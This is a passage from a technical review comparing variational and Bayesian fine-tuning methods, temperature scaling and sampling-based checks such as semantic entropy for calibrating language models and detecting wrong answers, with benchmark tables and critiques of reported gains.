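The experiments with equal computing budgets mostly graded finished texts, so they don't settle whether variational training makes a language model's probabilities more accurate. Most evidence on that question comes from multiple-choice tests of models fine-tuned on small datasets.

### Why small datasets make models overconfident

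Fine-tuning can make a model more accurate but worse calibrated. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an ordinary LoRA adapter for the open language model Qwen3-8B on 640 questions from WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning test with two options per question. Accuracy on test questions rose from 51.1% to 76.0%, but the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) also rose, from 1.66 to 2.61. Always giving each option a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69.

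This happens because a network that already answers every training question correctly can still lower its training loss by widening the gap between the logits of the right and wrong options. If the right option's logit is higher by $g$, the loss on the question is $\log(1 + e^{-g})$, which is 0.0067 for a gap of 5 and 0.00005 for a gap of 10. On a test question that the network gets wrong by the same gap, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{g})$, or roughly $g$. A network that is wrong on 24% of test questions, each time by a gap of 11, therefore has an average loss of about 2.6, which is what Qwen3-8B scored.

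Larger training sets reduce miscalibration. Ordinary LoRA had an ECE of 26.4% when trained on 160 WinoGrande questions and 5.3% when trained on 10,234. However, every run lasted 5,000 steps of four questions each, so training went through the smallest set 125 times and the largest about twice. Some of the improvement may come from less repetition.

A variational method can help when there are only a few hundred training examples, because many different adapters fit so little data. If seven of ten sampled adapters give an option a probability of 0.99 and three give it 0.01, the average is about 0.70, although each adapter is almost certain.

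### The standard benchmark

Samplawski and colleagues trace the usual protocol to a 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues on Laplace-LoRA, which applies the Laplace approximation to a trained adapter. The protocol uses six datasets:

- WinoGrande-S and WinoGrande-M have 640 and 2,558 training questions. In one of them, Ian volunteers to eat Dennis's tripe soup because somebody despises intestine, and the model has to say who.
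- ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA contain school science questions, nearly all with four options.
- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage.

Given a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a probability to each option, usually through the option's letter. Researchers then compute accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE) and negative log-likelihood. To measure performance on unfamiliar material, they train the model on OpenBookQA and test it on ARC and on subjects from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions.

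Two of the compared methods take different approaches from BLoB and IVON-LoRA. ScalaBL puts a Gaussian on only $r$ numbers per layer, where $r$ is the rank of the adapter, and inserts them between the matrices $B$ and $A$. Training-free Bayesianization takes a trained adapter and adds as much Gaussian noise as it can without noticeably worsening the fit to a chosen dataset.

The table averages results over the five datasets that all three studies used, so it excludes BoolQ. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE, both in percent. The first column comes from Lin and colleagues, who kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The second comes from Cong and colleagues, who used the network at the end of training, and the third comes from Samplawski and colleagues. Methods are comparable only within a column.

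| Method | Llama-2-7B, early stopping | Llama-2-7B, end of training | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 73.9 / 20.1 | 74.1 / 24.6 | 87.5 / 11.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 73.7 / 7.1 | – | 87.5 / 6.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 73.6 / 19.2 | 74.4 / 22.8 | 87.6 / 11.1 |
| Ensemble of checkpoints from one run | 73.8 / 17.5 | – | – |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | – | – | 87.7 / 9.2 |
| Gaussian fitted to checkpoints (SWAG) | – | 75.6 / 9.5 | – |
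| Laplace-LoRA | 74.2 / 5.4 | 73.7 / 7.9 | 86.8 / 22.8 |
| BLoB, ten draws | 75.7 / 5.9 | – | 88.2 / 4.9 |
| IVON-LoRA, mean weights | – | 77.4 / 19.5 | – |
| IVON-LoRA, ten draws | – | 76.2 / 12.2 | – |
| ScalaBL | – | – | 87.5 / 4.8 |
| Training-free Bayesianization | – | – | 87.5 / 9.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, four draws | 76.3 / 5.6 | – | – |

Temperature scaling achieves most of the ECE reduction that the best Bayesian method does. In the first column, it cuts ECE from 20.1% to 7.1%, compared with 5.4% for the best Bayesian method. In the third, it cuts ECE from 11.2% to 6.1%, compared with 4.8%. Monte Carlo dropout barely helps. Averaging ten separately trained adapters helps only moderately, perhaps because all ten overfit the same few questions.

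### What "up to 84%" means

Lin and colleagues write that Bayesian-LoRA reduces ECE by up to 84%. That figure is for WinoGrande-S, where ECE fell from 30.8% with ordinary LoRA to 4.9%. Across all six datasets the reductions range from 40% to 88%, with a median of about 68%. (The largest is on WinoGrande-M, so the advertised maximum is slightly too low.)

The typical gain over temperature scaling is much smaller. Average calibration error across the six datasets falls from 6.4% with temperature scaling to 5.0% with variational training, but temperature scaling is better calibrated on both ARC datasets, with an error of 4.6% against 9.2% on ARC-Challenge. This comparison is also imperfect, because the results for temperature scaling and ordinary LoRA probably come from different training runs. Temperature scaling can't change accuracy, yet its accuracy on WinoGrande-S is a point lower than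 that of ordinary LoRA.

Low ECE can also hide serious errors. On WinoGrande-S, Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest ECE but a negative log-likelihood of 0.79, worse than BLoB's 0.63 and the 0.69 obtained by giving both answers a probability of 50%. A small number of very confident mistakes would produce this pattern.

Some of the improvement may come from label smoothing, which Lin and colleagues used in training. It lowers the target probability for the right answer to slightly below 1, which discourages extreme confidence without requiring a distribution over weights. They state that all methods shared the same hyperparameters, but ordinary LoRA's ECE of 30.8% at 68.0% accuracy implies an average confidence of nearly 99%, which is surprisingly high for a network trained with smoothing.

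The improvement in calibration doesn't seem to come from the more flexible posterior. When Lin and colleagues removed the normalizing flow, ECE on OpenBookQA rose only from 5.7% to 5.8%, but accuracy fell from 81.6% to 79.0%.

### The mean of the posterior or its draws

IVON-LoRA has a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Over all six datasets, Cong and colleagues report an accuracy of 76.1% and an ECE of 21.8% for AdamW. Using the mean weights of the IVON posterior gives 78.9% and 17.2%, and averaging over ten draws gives 77.8% and 10.6%. The accuracy gain therefore comes entirely from variational training, while sampling lowers accuracy by 1.1 points and ECE by another 6.6 points.

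The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. On ARC-Challenge, sampling cut ECE from 25.8% to 10.7% but lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 66.3%, slightly below AdamW. On OpenBookQA, it cut ECE from 11.2% to 3.3% and lowered accuracy by only half a point. On the two WinoGrande datasets, accuracy barely changed and ECE stayed above 21%. On WinoGrande-M, the ten draws had a worse negative log-likelihood than AdamW, at 2.16 compared with 2.03.

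Cong and colleagues didn't apply temperature scaling to the model with the mean weights. This would have left its higher accuracy unchanged and needed only one forward pass per question. It might well have given a lower ECE than the 10.6% from sampling, since temperature scaling reduced ordinary LoRA's average ECE to 6.4% in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. The best use of IVON for multiple-choice questions may be to train with it and then recalibrate a single network.

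### Whether the rankings hold under one protocol

Samplawski and colleagues ran most of these methods, but not IVON-LoRA or Bayesian-LoRA, with the same code, data and number of training steps on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and training-free Bayesianization at every model size. Ordinary LoRA became better calibrated as the models grew, with its ECE falling from 20.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 4.6% at 14 billion.

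Laplace-LoRA has the lowest average ECE in both Llama-2 columns of the table but the highest for Qwen3-8B. On ARC-Easy its accuracy was 96.3% and its ECE 35.1%, so it must have been severely underconfident. Its ECE grew with model size, from 5.0% for the smallest model to 40.8% for the largest. Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original implementation, and settings that suited Llama-2 may not suit Qwen3. Even so, a user who adopted the method because of the earlier results would have made calibration much worse.

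Training-free Bayesianization did well on the easier datasets but left ECE on WinoGrande-S at 19.9%, compared with 22.7% for ordinary LoRA and 12.6% for temperature scaling. A plausible reason is that Samplawski and colleagues chose the noise level by checking how well the model still fit the training questions. An overfitted adapter has almost no loss on those questions, so even a little noise may raise the loss by more than the method allows.

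The smallest model shows why ECE shouldn't be read alone. On WinoGrande-S, BLoB's ECE was 1.6%, while ordinary LoRA's was 40.1%. But BLoB's accuracy was 50.1% and its negative log-likelihood was 0.694, about what random guessing between two options would give. BLoB had failed to learn the task, while ordinary LoRA reached 57.4% accuracy.

With larger models, BLoB does seem to offer something beyond calibration. On WinoGrande-M with Qwen3-8B, its accuracy was 82.6%, compared with 81.3% for the temperature-scaled network, and its Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) was 0.259, compared with 0.300. Part of the Brier gap reflects the higher accuracy, and part may reflect better ranking of answers by confidence, but none of the benchmark's usual scores isolates ranking ability. Lin and colleagues argue that better-calibrated confidence makes it easier to skip questions the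 model will get wrong, but on two-option questions, temperature scaling improves calibration without changing which answers a user would skip first.

The advantage of Bayesian methods mostly disappeared as the training set grew. With 10,234 WinoGrande questions, negative log-likelihood was 0.362 for ordinary LoRA, 0.356 for BLoB and 0.338 for Laplace-LoRA. ScalaBL's ECE was only 2.3%, but its accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 85.9% for ordinary LoRA.

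Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should collect a validation set and use temperature scaling. Their WinoGrande experiments make this advice look better than it is, because they had 30,164 validation questions for fitting a single number, the temperature, and as few as 160 questions for training. In practice, anyone with that many labelled questions would train on most of them. The advice looks sounder on ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, where validation sets of 299 and 500 questions were enough for temperature scaling to match BLoB.

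The ranking changed again when the researchers used uncertainty to choose training data. Each model started with ten labelled examples of matching a plotted curve to one of four formulas. In every round, the researchers trained it from scratch, then added the ten most informative examples from a random thousand. They measured informativeness by entropy for deterministic methods and by the mutual information between the answer and the weights for Bayesian ones. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA achieved better log-likelihood than the deterministic ones. ScalaBL did especially well, while BLoB was about level with Monte Carlo dropout. This is a more promising use of weight sampling, although the better log-likelihood could also come from less overfitting on tiny datasets, regardless of which examples were chosen.

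### Questions from outside the training domain

In theory, weight sampling should help most on unfamiliar questions. Lin and colleagues trained on OpenBookQA and tested on the two ARC datasets and four MMLU subjects (computer science, engineering, law and health). Average ECE across the six tests was 30.0% for ordinary LoRA, 15.3% for BLoB, 14.7% for temperature scaling, 12.9% for Laplace-LoRA and 12.4% for Bayesian-LoRA. Temperature scaling thus halved the error, even with a temperature fitted on familiar questions. But its results varied a lot between random seeds, with standard deviations of about five points on the MMLU subjects, and Bayesian-LoRA was clearly better on law (16.5% against 22.7%).

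In a similar test, Samplawski and colleagues found that the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had an average ECE over five MMLU subjects of 30.6% with ordinary LoRA, 14.2% with temperature scaling and 13.7% with BLoB. They also asked a vision-language model yes-or-no questions about medical images with heavy added noise. Ordinary LoRA remained confident in its wrong answers, while several Bayesian methods became much less confident, but temperature scaling was again competitive.

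### From answer letters to written text

Choosing among letters is classification, and good calibration there doesn't necessarily carry over to written text. Lin and colleagues tested prediction of each next token in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Ordinary LoRA was already well calibrated, with a test ECE of 1.48%, and Bayesian-LoRA with two draws lowered it only to 1.41%. Negative log-likelihood improved from 1.75 to 1.66. Among the 5% of tokens where ordinary LoRA was least certain, ECE fell from 1.60% to 1.26%. Because people wrote the test text, these results don't show how well calibrated a network is when it continues text it generated itself.

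The temperature-scaling baseline in this experiment looks faulty, because it raised negative log-likelihood on the validation text from 1.76 to 1.78. A temperature chosen to minimize the loss on that text can't raise it, since $T = 1$ would leave the loss unchanged. Lin and colleagues must have chosen the temperature in some other way, so the comparison probably understates how well temperature scaling works.

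They also fine-tuned two larger models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems that need several steps of reasoning. Both were instruction-tuned, meaning already trained to follow requests. One has 14 billion parameters, and the other is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, of which it uses about three billion for each token. The table gives the negative log-likelihood and ECE of the chain of thought (the written reasoning), followed by the accuracy of the final answer.

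| Method | Qwen2.5-14B: NLL | ECE | Accuracy | Qwen3-30B: NLL | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.17 | 12.2% | 49.8% | 1.10 | 9.0% | 61.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.96 | 10.7% | 49.9% | 1.02 | 8.9% | 61.7% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.81 | 7.1% | 49.8% | 0.90 | 7.1% | 61.8% |
| BLoB, ten draws | 1.21 | 8.4% | 47.2% | 0.99 | 7.2% | 60.4% |
| Bayesian-LoRA, four draws | 0.51 | 5.8% | 51.1% | 0.72 | 6.3% | 61.9% |

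Bayesian-LoRA has the best result for a variational adapter on written text. It roughly halved ECE for the smaller model and cut it by about 30% for the larger one, with no loss of accuracy. Temperature scaling did little, unlike in the multiple-choice tests, but the problem with the WikiText-2 baseline is a reason to be cautious about this baseline too. The results also have no error bars. Lin and colleagues' other headline figure, a 76% reduction in negative log-likelihood, is for the smaller model, and the reduction for the larger one is 34%.

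Both scores measure calibration on the reasoning, not the final answer. Many steps in a solution follow routinely from earlier ones, so a network can assign sensible probabilities to most of them even if its confidence does not indicate that its answer is wrong. The experiment would have been more useful if it had also measured how well each method's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

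### Variational training from scratch

Adapters leave nearly all of a model's weights fixed, but Shen and colleagues used IVON to train every weight of three models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They compared the perplexity of these models with that of models trained with AdamW. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token.

| Parameters | AdamW | IVON |
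|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 |

The largest model improved by about 0.03 in negative log-likelihood per token. Averaging predictions over the posterior lowered perplexity further, but only with at least nine draws, each of which requires a separate run of the model for every token.

The paper's main calibration results are for image classifiers. On ImageNet, the network trained with AdamW had an ECE of 6.6%. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older optimizer that often suits image classifiers better, gave 3.8%, the IVON mean gave 3.5%, and 64 draws from the posterior gave 2.2%. Switching from AdamW to SGD, which is also deterministic, therefore achieved most of the improvement, though sampling reduced ECE further.

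### Random neurons and random routing

Ruffenach put the randomness in the hidden units of a small transformer, which improved predictions but not always calibration. In the main comparison, on about 20,000 examples of stories written from prompts, variational neurons lowered perplexity from 119.0 to 105.3 but raised ECE from 3.5% to 5.1%. In a smaller comparison on 2,000 examples, they lowered both perplexity, from 255 to 198, and ECE, from 6.0% to 4.4%.

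The variational neurons seem to have worked largely as a regularizer. The deterministic network performed best after three passes through the data and then got worse, while the variational one was still improving after five. Nearly all the useful randomness was in the first of three layers, since in the other two the learned distributions had become almost identical to the prior. The variational network's most probable next token changed between repeated runs about a quarter of the time. Ruffenach treats this variation as a sign of informative uncertainty, but didn't test whether the tokens that changed were more often wrong.

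Random routing gave much larger gains in calibration, though only on multiple-choice questions. Li and Wicker fine-tuned three pretrained mixture-of-experts models on OpenBookQA and compared ordinary routing with their best variational router:

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, variational | ECE, ordinary | ECE, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, 3 billion parameters | 74.6% | 74.0% | 25.2% | 1.5% |
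| Qwen, 2.7 billion | 80.4% | 80.2% | 12.7% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek, 16 billion | 80.2% | 80.0% | 16.8% | 5.4% |

The headline reduction of 94% is for Granite, while the largest model had a reduction of 68%. Monte Carlo dropout in the router achieved much of the effect, with ECEs of 3.7%, 6.4% and 10.3%. The "Temp-Scale" baseline applies its temperature to the choice of experts rather than the output logits, so the experiment doesn't include ordinary temperature scaling, which was the strongest simple competitor in the adapter benchmarks.

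Li and Wicker also used the variance of the router's scores to tell OpenBookQA questions from those of other datasets. For Granite, this gave an average AUROC of 0.749, compared with 0.652 for the entropy of the ordinary router. The gain came mainly from medical and legal questions. On ARC-Easy, whose questions resemble the training data, the variance did no better than the ordinary router's entropy (0.609 against 0.612).

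## Detecting wrong answers in open-ended question answering

Most people ask questions that, unlike multiple-choice tests, don't come with a list of options, so the network has to write its own answer. A common way to check that answer is to sample several from the same network and see whether they agree. To justify its extra computation, weight sampling has to expose wrong answers that this check misses.

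### Semantic entropy

The standard version of the check is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023 and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed further in *Nature* in 2024. It needs only a deterministic network and word sampling, and it tries to count differences in meaning while ignoring differences in wording. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, set out the usual procedure:

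1. Sample several answers to the question, at a temperature high enough for them to vary.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare each later answer with one representative of every existing group. A separate model judges whether each of the two texts entails the other. If so, the answer joins that group, and if no group fits, it starts a new one.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups, where $p(C_j)$ is the share of answers in group $C_j$:

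$$\text{SE} = -\sum_j p(C_j) \log_2 p(C_j)$$

Suppose a network answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" five times, with "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". Grouping these answers by meaning gives shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is $0.44 + 0.46 + 0.46 \approx 1.37$ bits. Counting every wording separately would give 2.32 bits, the same as if the network had named five different cities. If all five answers were "Sydney", the semantic entropy would be zero even though the answer is wrong.

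The grouping can also go wrong. "Canberra, founded in 1913" entails "Canberra", but not the reverse, so a judge that requires entailment in both directions separates them and raises the entropy, even though both give the same answer. The number of samples also matters. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) matched the original method's detection quality with 59% of the samples by estimating the entropy more carefully. Its method is Bayesian, but the prior and posterior are over the entropy, not the network's weights.

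### How it compares with other detectors in 2026

Semantic entropy does poorly in recent benchmarks. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on the same generated answers from 17 datasets. The table gives the average AUROC over eight question-answering datasets for the four models they tested in full.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
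| Semantic entropy of five answers | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Word overlap among five answers | 0.657 | 0.710 | 0.595 | 0.609 |
| Perplexity of one answer | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Best detector trained on internal activations | 0.820 | 0.784 | 0.809 | 0.783 |

The perplexity of a single answer, which takes almost no computation, beat semantic entropy on all four models. The comparison somewhat disadvantages semantic entropy, because it used only five answers and two of the eight datasets are multiple-choice, where there are few differences in wording for it to ignore. Even so, a weight-sampling method would have to beat more than semantic entropy to outperform the best a deterministic network can do. None of the benchmark's 16 detectors samples weights, so it provides no direct evidence on whether doing so would help.

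The results for a newer model are no better. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on seven datasets of 30 to 200 questions each. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.51 on four of them, which is chance level, and about 0.62 on the other three. A score built from the token probabilities of the same sampled answers had AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.81.

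### An early case for model uncertainty

In *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, Xiao and Wang (2021) argued that disagreement between networks is a better sign of invented content than ordinary entropy. They used a deep ensemble of five networks for each of four image-captioning architectures. For each word in a caption, they computed the average entropy per network and the mutual information between the word and the choice of network. They counted an object as invented if it was not in the image.

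All the correlations with invention were weak, but mutual information correlated more strongly than average entropy for every architecture (0.27 to 0.36, compared with 0.13 to 0.30). The gap was largest for the transformer (0.269 against 0.131) and very small for the simplest architecture (0.313 against 0.299).

Xiao and Wang then used the scores to change the captions. Their version of beam search subtracts a multiple of each candidate's uncertainty from its log-probability, which makes uncertain words less likely to be chosen. For one architecture, ordinary beam search produced 7,328 object mentions, of which 5.5% were invented. Penalizing mutual information left 6,912 mentions with 4.2% invented, and penalizing average entropy left 6,800 with 4.7% invented. A heavy penalty on average entropy turned 28.4% of the captions into generic statements, such as that there was no image to describe.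 The heaviest penalty on mutual information reduced the invented share to 3.6%, but it removed about four correct mentions for every invented one.

The results for writing sentences from Wikipedia tables were less convincing. Human raters judged 100 sentences at each setting. A moderate penalty on mutual information raised the share of faithful sentences from 79% to 84% but lowered the share of fluent ones from 92% to 83%. With so few sentences, the gain in faithfulness could easily be chance. Doubling the penalty brought faithfulness back to 80% and reduced fluency to 73%. Ordinary predictive entropy already separated the best and worst sentences well on this task. Raters found 99% of sentences faithful among the 5% with the lowest entropy and 41% among the 5% with the highest.

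In the captioning experiments, disagreement beat average entropy at finding errors, whereas Malinin and Gales found that total uncertainty beat disagreement for translation. The different definitions of an error may explain this. A network can spread probability over several ways of describing the same objects, which raises its entropy but not the number of invented objects. BLEU, which Malinin and Gales used, does penalize unexpected phrasing. Semantic entropy also removes uncertainty about phrasing and needs only one network, so the captioning results don't show that an ensemble would beat it.

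### The same network with and without noise

The most direct test of weight sampling against word sampling comes from Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*. They sampled ten answers per question from a language model at a temperature of 0.5, then did the same while adding random noise to the activations in about the top third of its layers. Adding a constant to a unit's activation has nearly the same effect as changing its bias, which is one of the network's weights. They kept the noise fixed throughout each answer, so each answer came from one slightly altered network.

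They grouped the answers by exact match or by similarity of meaning and used the entropy over groups to predict whether the majority answer was wrong. The table shows AUROC without and with noise on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA), and trivia questions with free-form answers (TriviaQA).

| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
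| Gemma-2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

Adding noise never made detection worse. The average gain was 0.046 on mathematics, 0.020 on commonsense questions and only 0.011 on trivia. Liu and colleagues suggest that long chains of reasoning give the noise more steps to accumulate over. If so, noise would help least with short factual answers, which give a user the least information for judging whether they are right.

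Liu and colleagues partly rule out the simpler explanation that any extra randomness helps, which was plausible because 0.5 is a fairly low temperature. With Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 brought no further gain, but adding noise at 0.8 did. They also turned off word sampling and used noise alone. The entropy of those answers correlated at 0.58 with the entropy from word sampling alone, so the two sources of variety overlap but are not interchangeable.

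A control with fixed weights did nearly as well as noise on trivia. Shuffling the worked examples in the prompts raised the AUROC of Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA from 0.774 to 0.783, compared with 0.785 for noise and 0.792 for both together. On GSM8K, shuffling had no effect, while noise raised the AUROC by 0.062. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, the choice of score mattered more than the noise. Noise raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.757 to 0.772, but length-normalized predictive entropy reached 0.793 without noise.

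Calling the noise a posterior is also questionable. Liu and colleagues drew the noise for every altered unit from the same range, regardless of the evidence about that unit in the training data, and tuned its size on validation questions. The experiment shows that nearby networks sometimes disagree on questions where one network's samples agree. Sampling from a fitted posterior might give more informative neighbours, or the posterior might be too narrow to produce any disagreement.

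### Five adapters on one model

In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) compared many more methods. They trained five adapters for each combination of training dataset and language model (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B). Unlike draws from a variational posterior, these adapters deliberately differ in rank, learning rate, the layers they modify and the resampled training data, so their disagreement partly reflects the experimenters' choices.

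The method keeps the lowest and highest probability that any adapter assigns to each answer, rather than averaging the adapters. It returns a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every other answer. Suppose one adapter assigns 0.9 to "Canberra" and 0.05 to "Sydney", while another assigns them 0.4 and 0.5. The average favours Canberra by 0.65 to 0.275, but the method returns both answers because Canberra's lowest probability (0.4) is below Sydney's highest (0.5). For open-ended answers, the method first groups texts that all the adapters classify as equivalent. It also adds the probability of every text it did not generate to the upper bounds, which makes it less likely to return a single answer.

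The first three columns of the table give accuracy, averaged over the three models, after dropping the 20% of answers with the worst scores. CoQA contains conversational questions about a passage. The last two columns give average AUROCs for Gemma on the same three tasks, first for detecting its own wrong answers and then for detecting inputs where the experimenters had replaced the passage or question.

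| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without | Own errors | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy, untuned model | 77.0% | 78.0% | 68.8% | 0.788 | 0.601 |
| Semantic entropy, 16 answers, untuned model | 76.3% | 80.7% | 72.7% | 0.748 | 0.643 |
| Laplace approximation, one adapter, 20 draws | 77.8% | 87.8% | 69.5% | 0.820 | 0.706 |
| Entropy of the averaged adapters | 80.9% | 92.2% | 78.2% | 0.810 | 0.735 |
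| Mutual information between adapters | 81.0% | 86.5% | 72.3% | 0.739 | 0.759 |
| Lowest-probability score | 84.0% | 89.8% | 77.7% | 0.842 | 0.819 |

The abstract reports gains of up to 19 and 9.5 percentage points on CoQA and TriviaQA with the passage. The 19-point gain is over semantic entropy for Gemma on TriviaQA with the passage (72.5% to 91.5%), and the 9.5-point gain is over the Laplace approximation for Llama on CoQA (75.0% to 84.5%).

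Most of the 19 points probably come from fine-tuning. Semantic entropy ranked the untuned model's answers, while the new method ranked answers from adapters trained on the same kind of question. On that dataset, first-token entropy detected the untuned Gemma's errors as well as the new score detected the adapters' errors (AUROC 0.850 for both). The Laplace approximation, which also starts from a tuned adapter, reached 90.0% accuracy. Manchingal and colleagues do not report results for a single tuned adapter without weight sampling, which would isolate the effect of the sampling.

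Averaged over the three tasks and three models, the new score and the plain entropy of the same five adapters' average have almost identical accuracies, at 83.8%. The new score did better on CoQA and worse on TriviaQA with the passage. There were only 200 answers per model and task, so a difference of two or three points for one model on one task may be due to chance. For Gemma, the new score had a higher AUROC, especially on altered inputs.

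Mutual information was the worst score for detecting Gemma's errors and the second best for detecting altered inputs. This matches what Malinin and Gales found in machine translation.

Part of its weakness on errors comes from measuring disagreement at the first token, where a difference in capitalization counts as uncertainty about the answer. In one example, a question about a passage on Diwali asked what families make for the festival. Five Llama adapters gave the token "special" probabilities from 0.03 to 0.94, because some were more likely to capitalize it. Once the method had grouped the answers by meaning, every adapter gave the right one a probability of at least 0.77.

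The commitment rule worked well as a filter. With it, the models answered 31% to 48% of ordinary CoQA questions, depending on the model, and 91% to 96% of those answers were right. When the experimenters swapped in the wrong passage, the models answered only 4% to 8% of the questions. Filtering by entropy instead, with a threshold chosen to answer the same share of ordinary questions, let through up to 8% of the altered questions for the averaged adapters and up to 16% for the untuned model.

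### Wrong answers that a model repeats every time

Checks based on agreement between sampled answers fail when a network gives the same wrong answer every time, which is common. Li, Dai and Li sampled ten answers per question from Llama-3-8B on a reading-comprehension dataset, and all ten were identical for about 12% of its wrong answers. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked at questions where all the sampled answers had the same meaning. Their precision figures imply that 14% to 44% of these answers were wrong, depending on the model and dataset.

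Pawar and colleagues report the highest shares of wrong answers for which all samples fell into one group, ranging from 39% on ambiguous trivia questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts. The 99% may exaggerate the problem because they grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of a text), and two long summaries that differ in one figure can have almost identical embeddings. With GPT-5.4, a variant that uses the exact degree of similarity instead of groups had an AUROC of 0.750 on these summaries, compared with 0.492 for standard semantic entropy. Apparently, the samples differed in informative ways that the grouping discarded.

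A single network's probabilities still help when its answers really agree. Ma and colleagues averaged the logits of the generated tokens before the softmax, expecting their absolute size to reflect how much relevant training the model has had. On unanimous answers, this score had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67, compared with 0.5 for semantic entropy, which is always zero on such answers. Pawar and colleagues found that token-level uncertainty was typically higher for wrong unanimous answers than for right ones on six of seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of the wrong ones, depending on the dataset, had lower uncertainty than the median right answer.

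Training can make a single network's answers less repetitive. Li, Dai and Li fine-tuned three models on several differently worded versions of each correct answer, then trained them to produce varied sets of answers rather than repetitive ones. The AUROC of semantic entropy, averaged over three datasets, rose from 0.712 to 0.761. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.736, so about half of the gain did not depend on the varied wording. They found that the extra variety changed the meaning of the answers mainly when the model was wrong, presumably because a model that has learned the answer can reword it without changing its meaning.

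There is little evidence that other weight samples break the agreement. The noise experiments suggest that this sometimes happens, but Liu and colleagues don't report separate results for questions on which word sampling was unanimous. The gain on TriviaQA was only 0.011, so any effect there is probably small. The five adapters shared some errors even though they were designed to differ. On ordinary CoQA questions, about 6% of the answers they committed to were wrong. When given the wrong passage, they committed to an answer on 37 of 750 questions, and 26 of those answers were wrong. Draws from a variational posterior over one adapter would usually be more alike than these five, so they would probably share more errors.

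Separately trained models are a more promising source of disagreement. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, sampled answers from five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. They measured how similar each model's answers were to each other, then subtracted how similar they were to the other models' answers. This gap is large if, for example, one model always answers "Sydney" while the others answer "Canberra". When a model's own answers hardly varied, the gap was larger for wrong answers than for correct ones. Adding it to the usual self-consistency score improved the ranking of answers and decisions about when to abstain.

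Users can compute this score from the text alone, without any model's weights or probabilities. The five models are not samples from one posterior, and the method does not require them to be. They can differ in pretraining data and architecture, which a distribution over a single model's weights does not cover, but they can still share errors that are common in training data.

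## Measurements on families of already trained language models

Comparing models from different developers can reveal errors, but the models differ in too many ways for researchers to tell why their outputs disagree. Some developers have released families of networks that differ only in size or random seed, which researchers can use to measure how calibration and disagreement change with model size. Nearly all of these networks come from separate training runs, so the results are only indirect evidence about variational generators.

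### Calibration after pretraining

Pretrained language models seem to have little miscalibration for a variational method to remove. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tried to recalibrate 45 public models with 7 million to 73 billion parameters. Their corrections ranged from a single temperature to a small neural network, and used only the model's own next-token probabilities. On held-out web text, no correction lowered any model's log loss by as much as 0.34%, and temperature scaling lowered it by less than 0.05%. For the 23 Pythia and Qwen models, the ECE of the most probable token was between 0.4% and 1.6%. These figures are a lower limit on the miscalibration, since a more flexible correction might find more.

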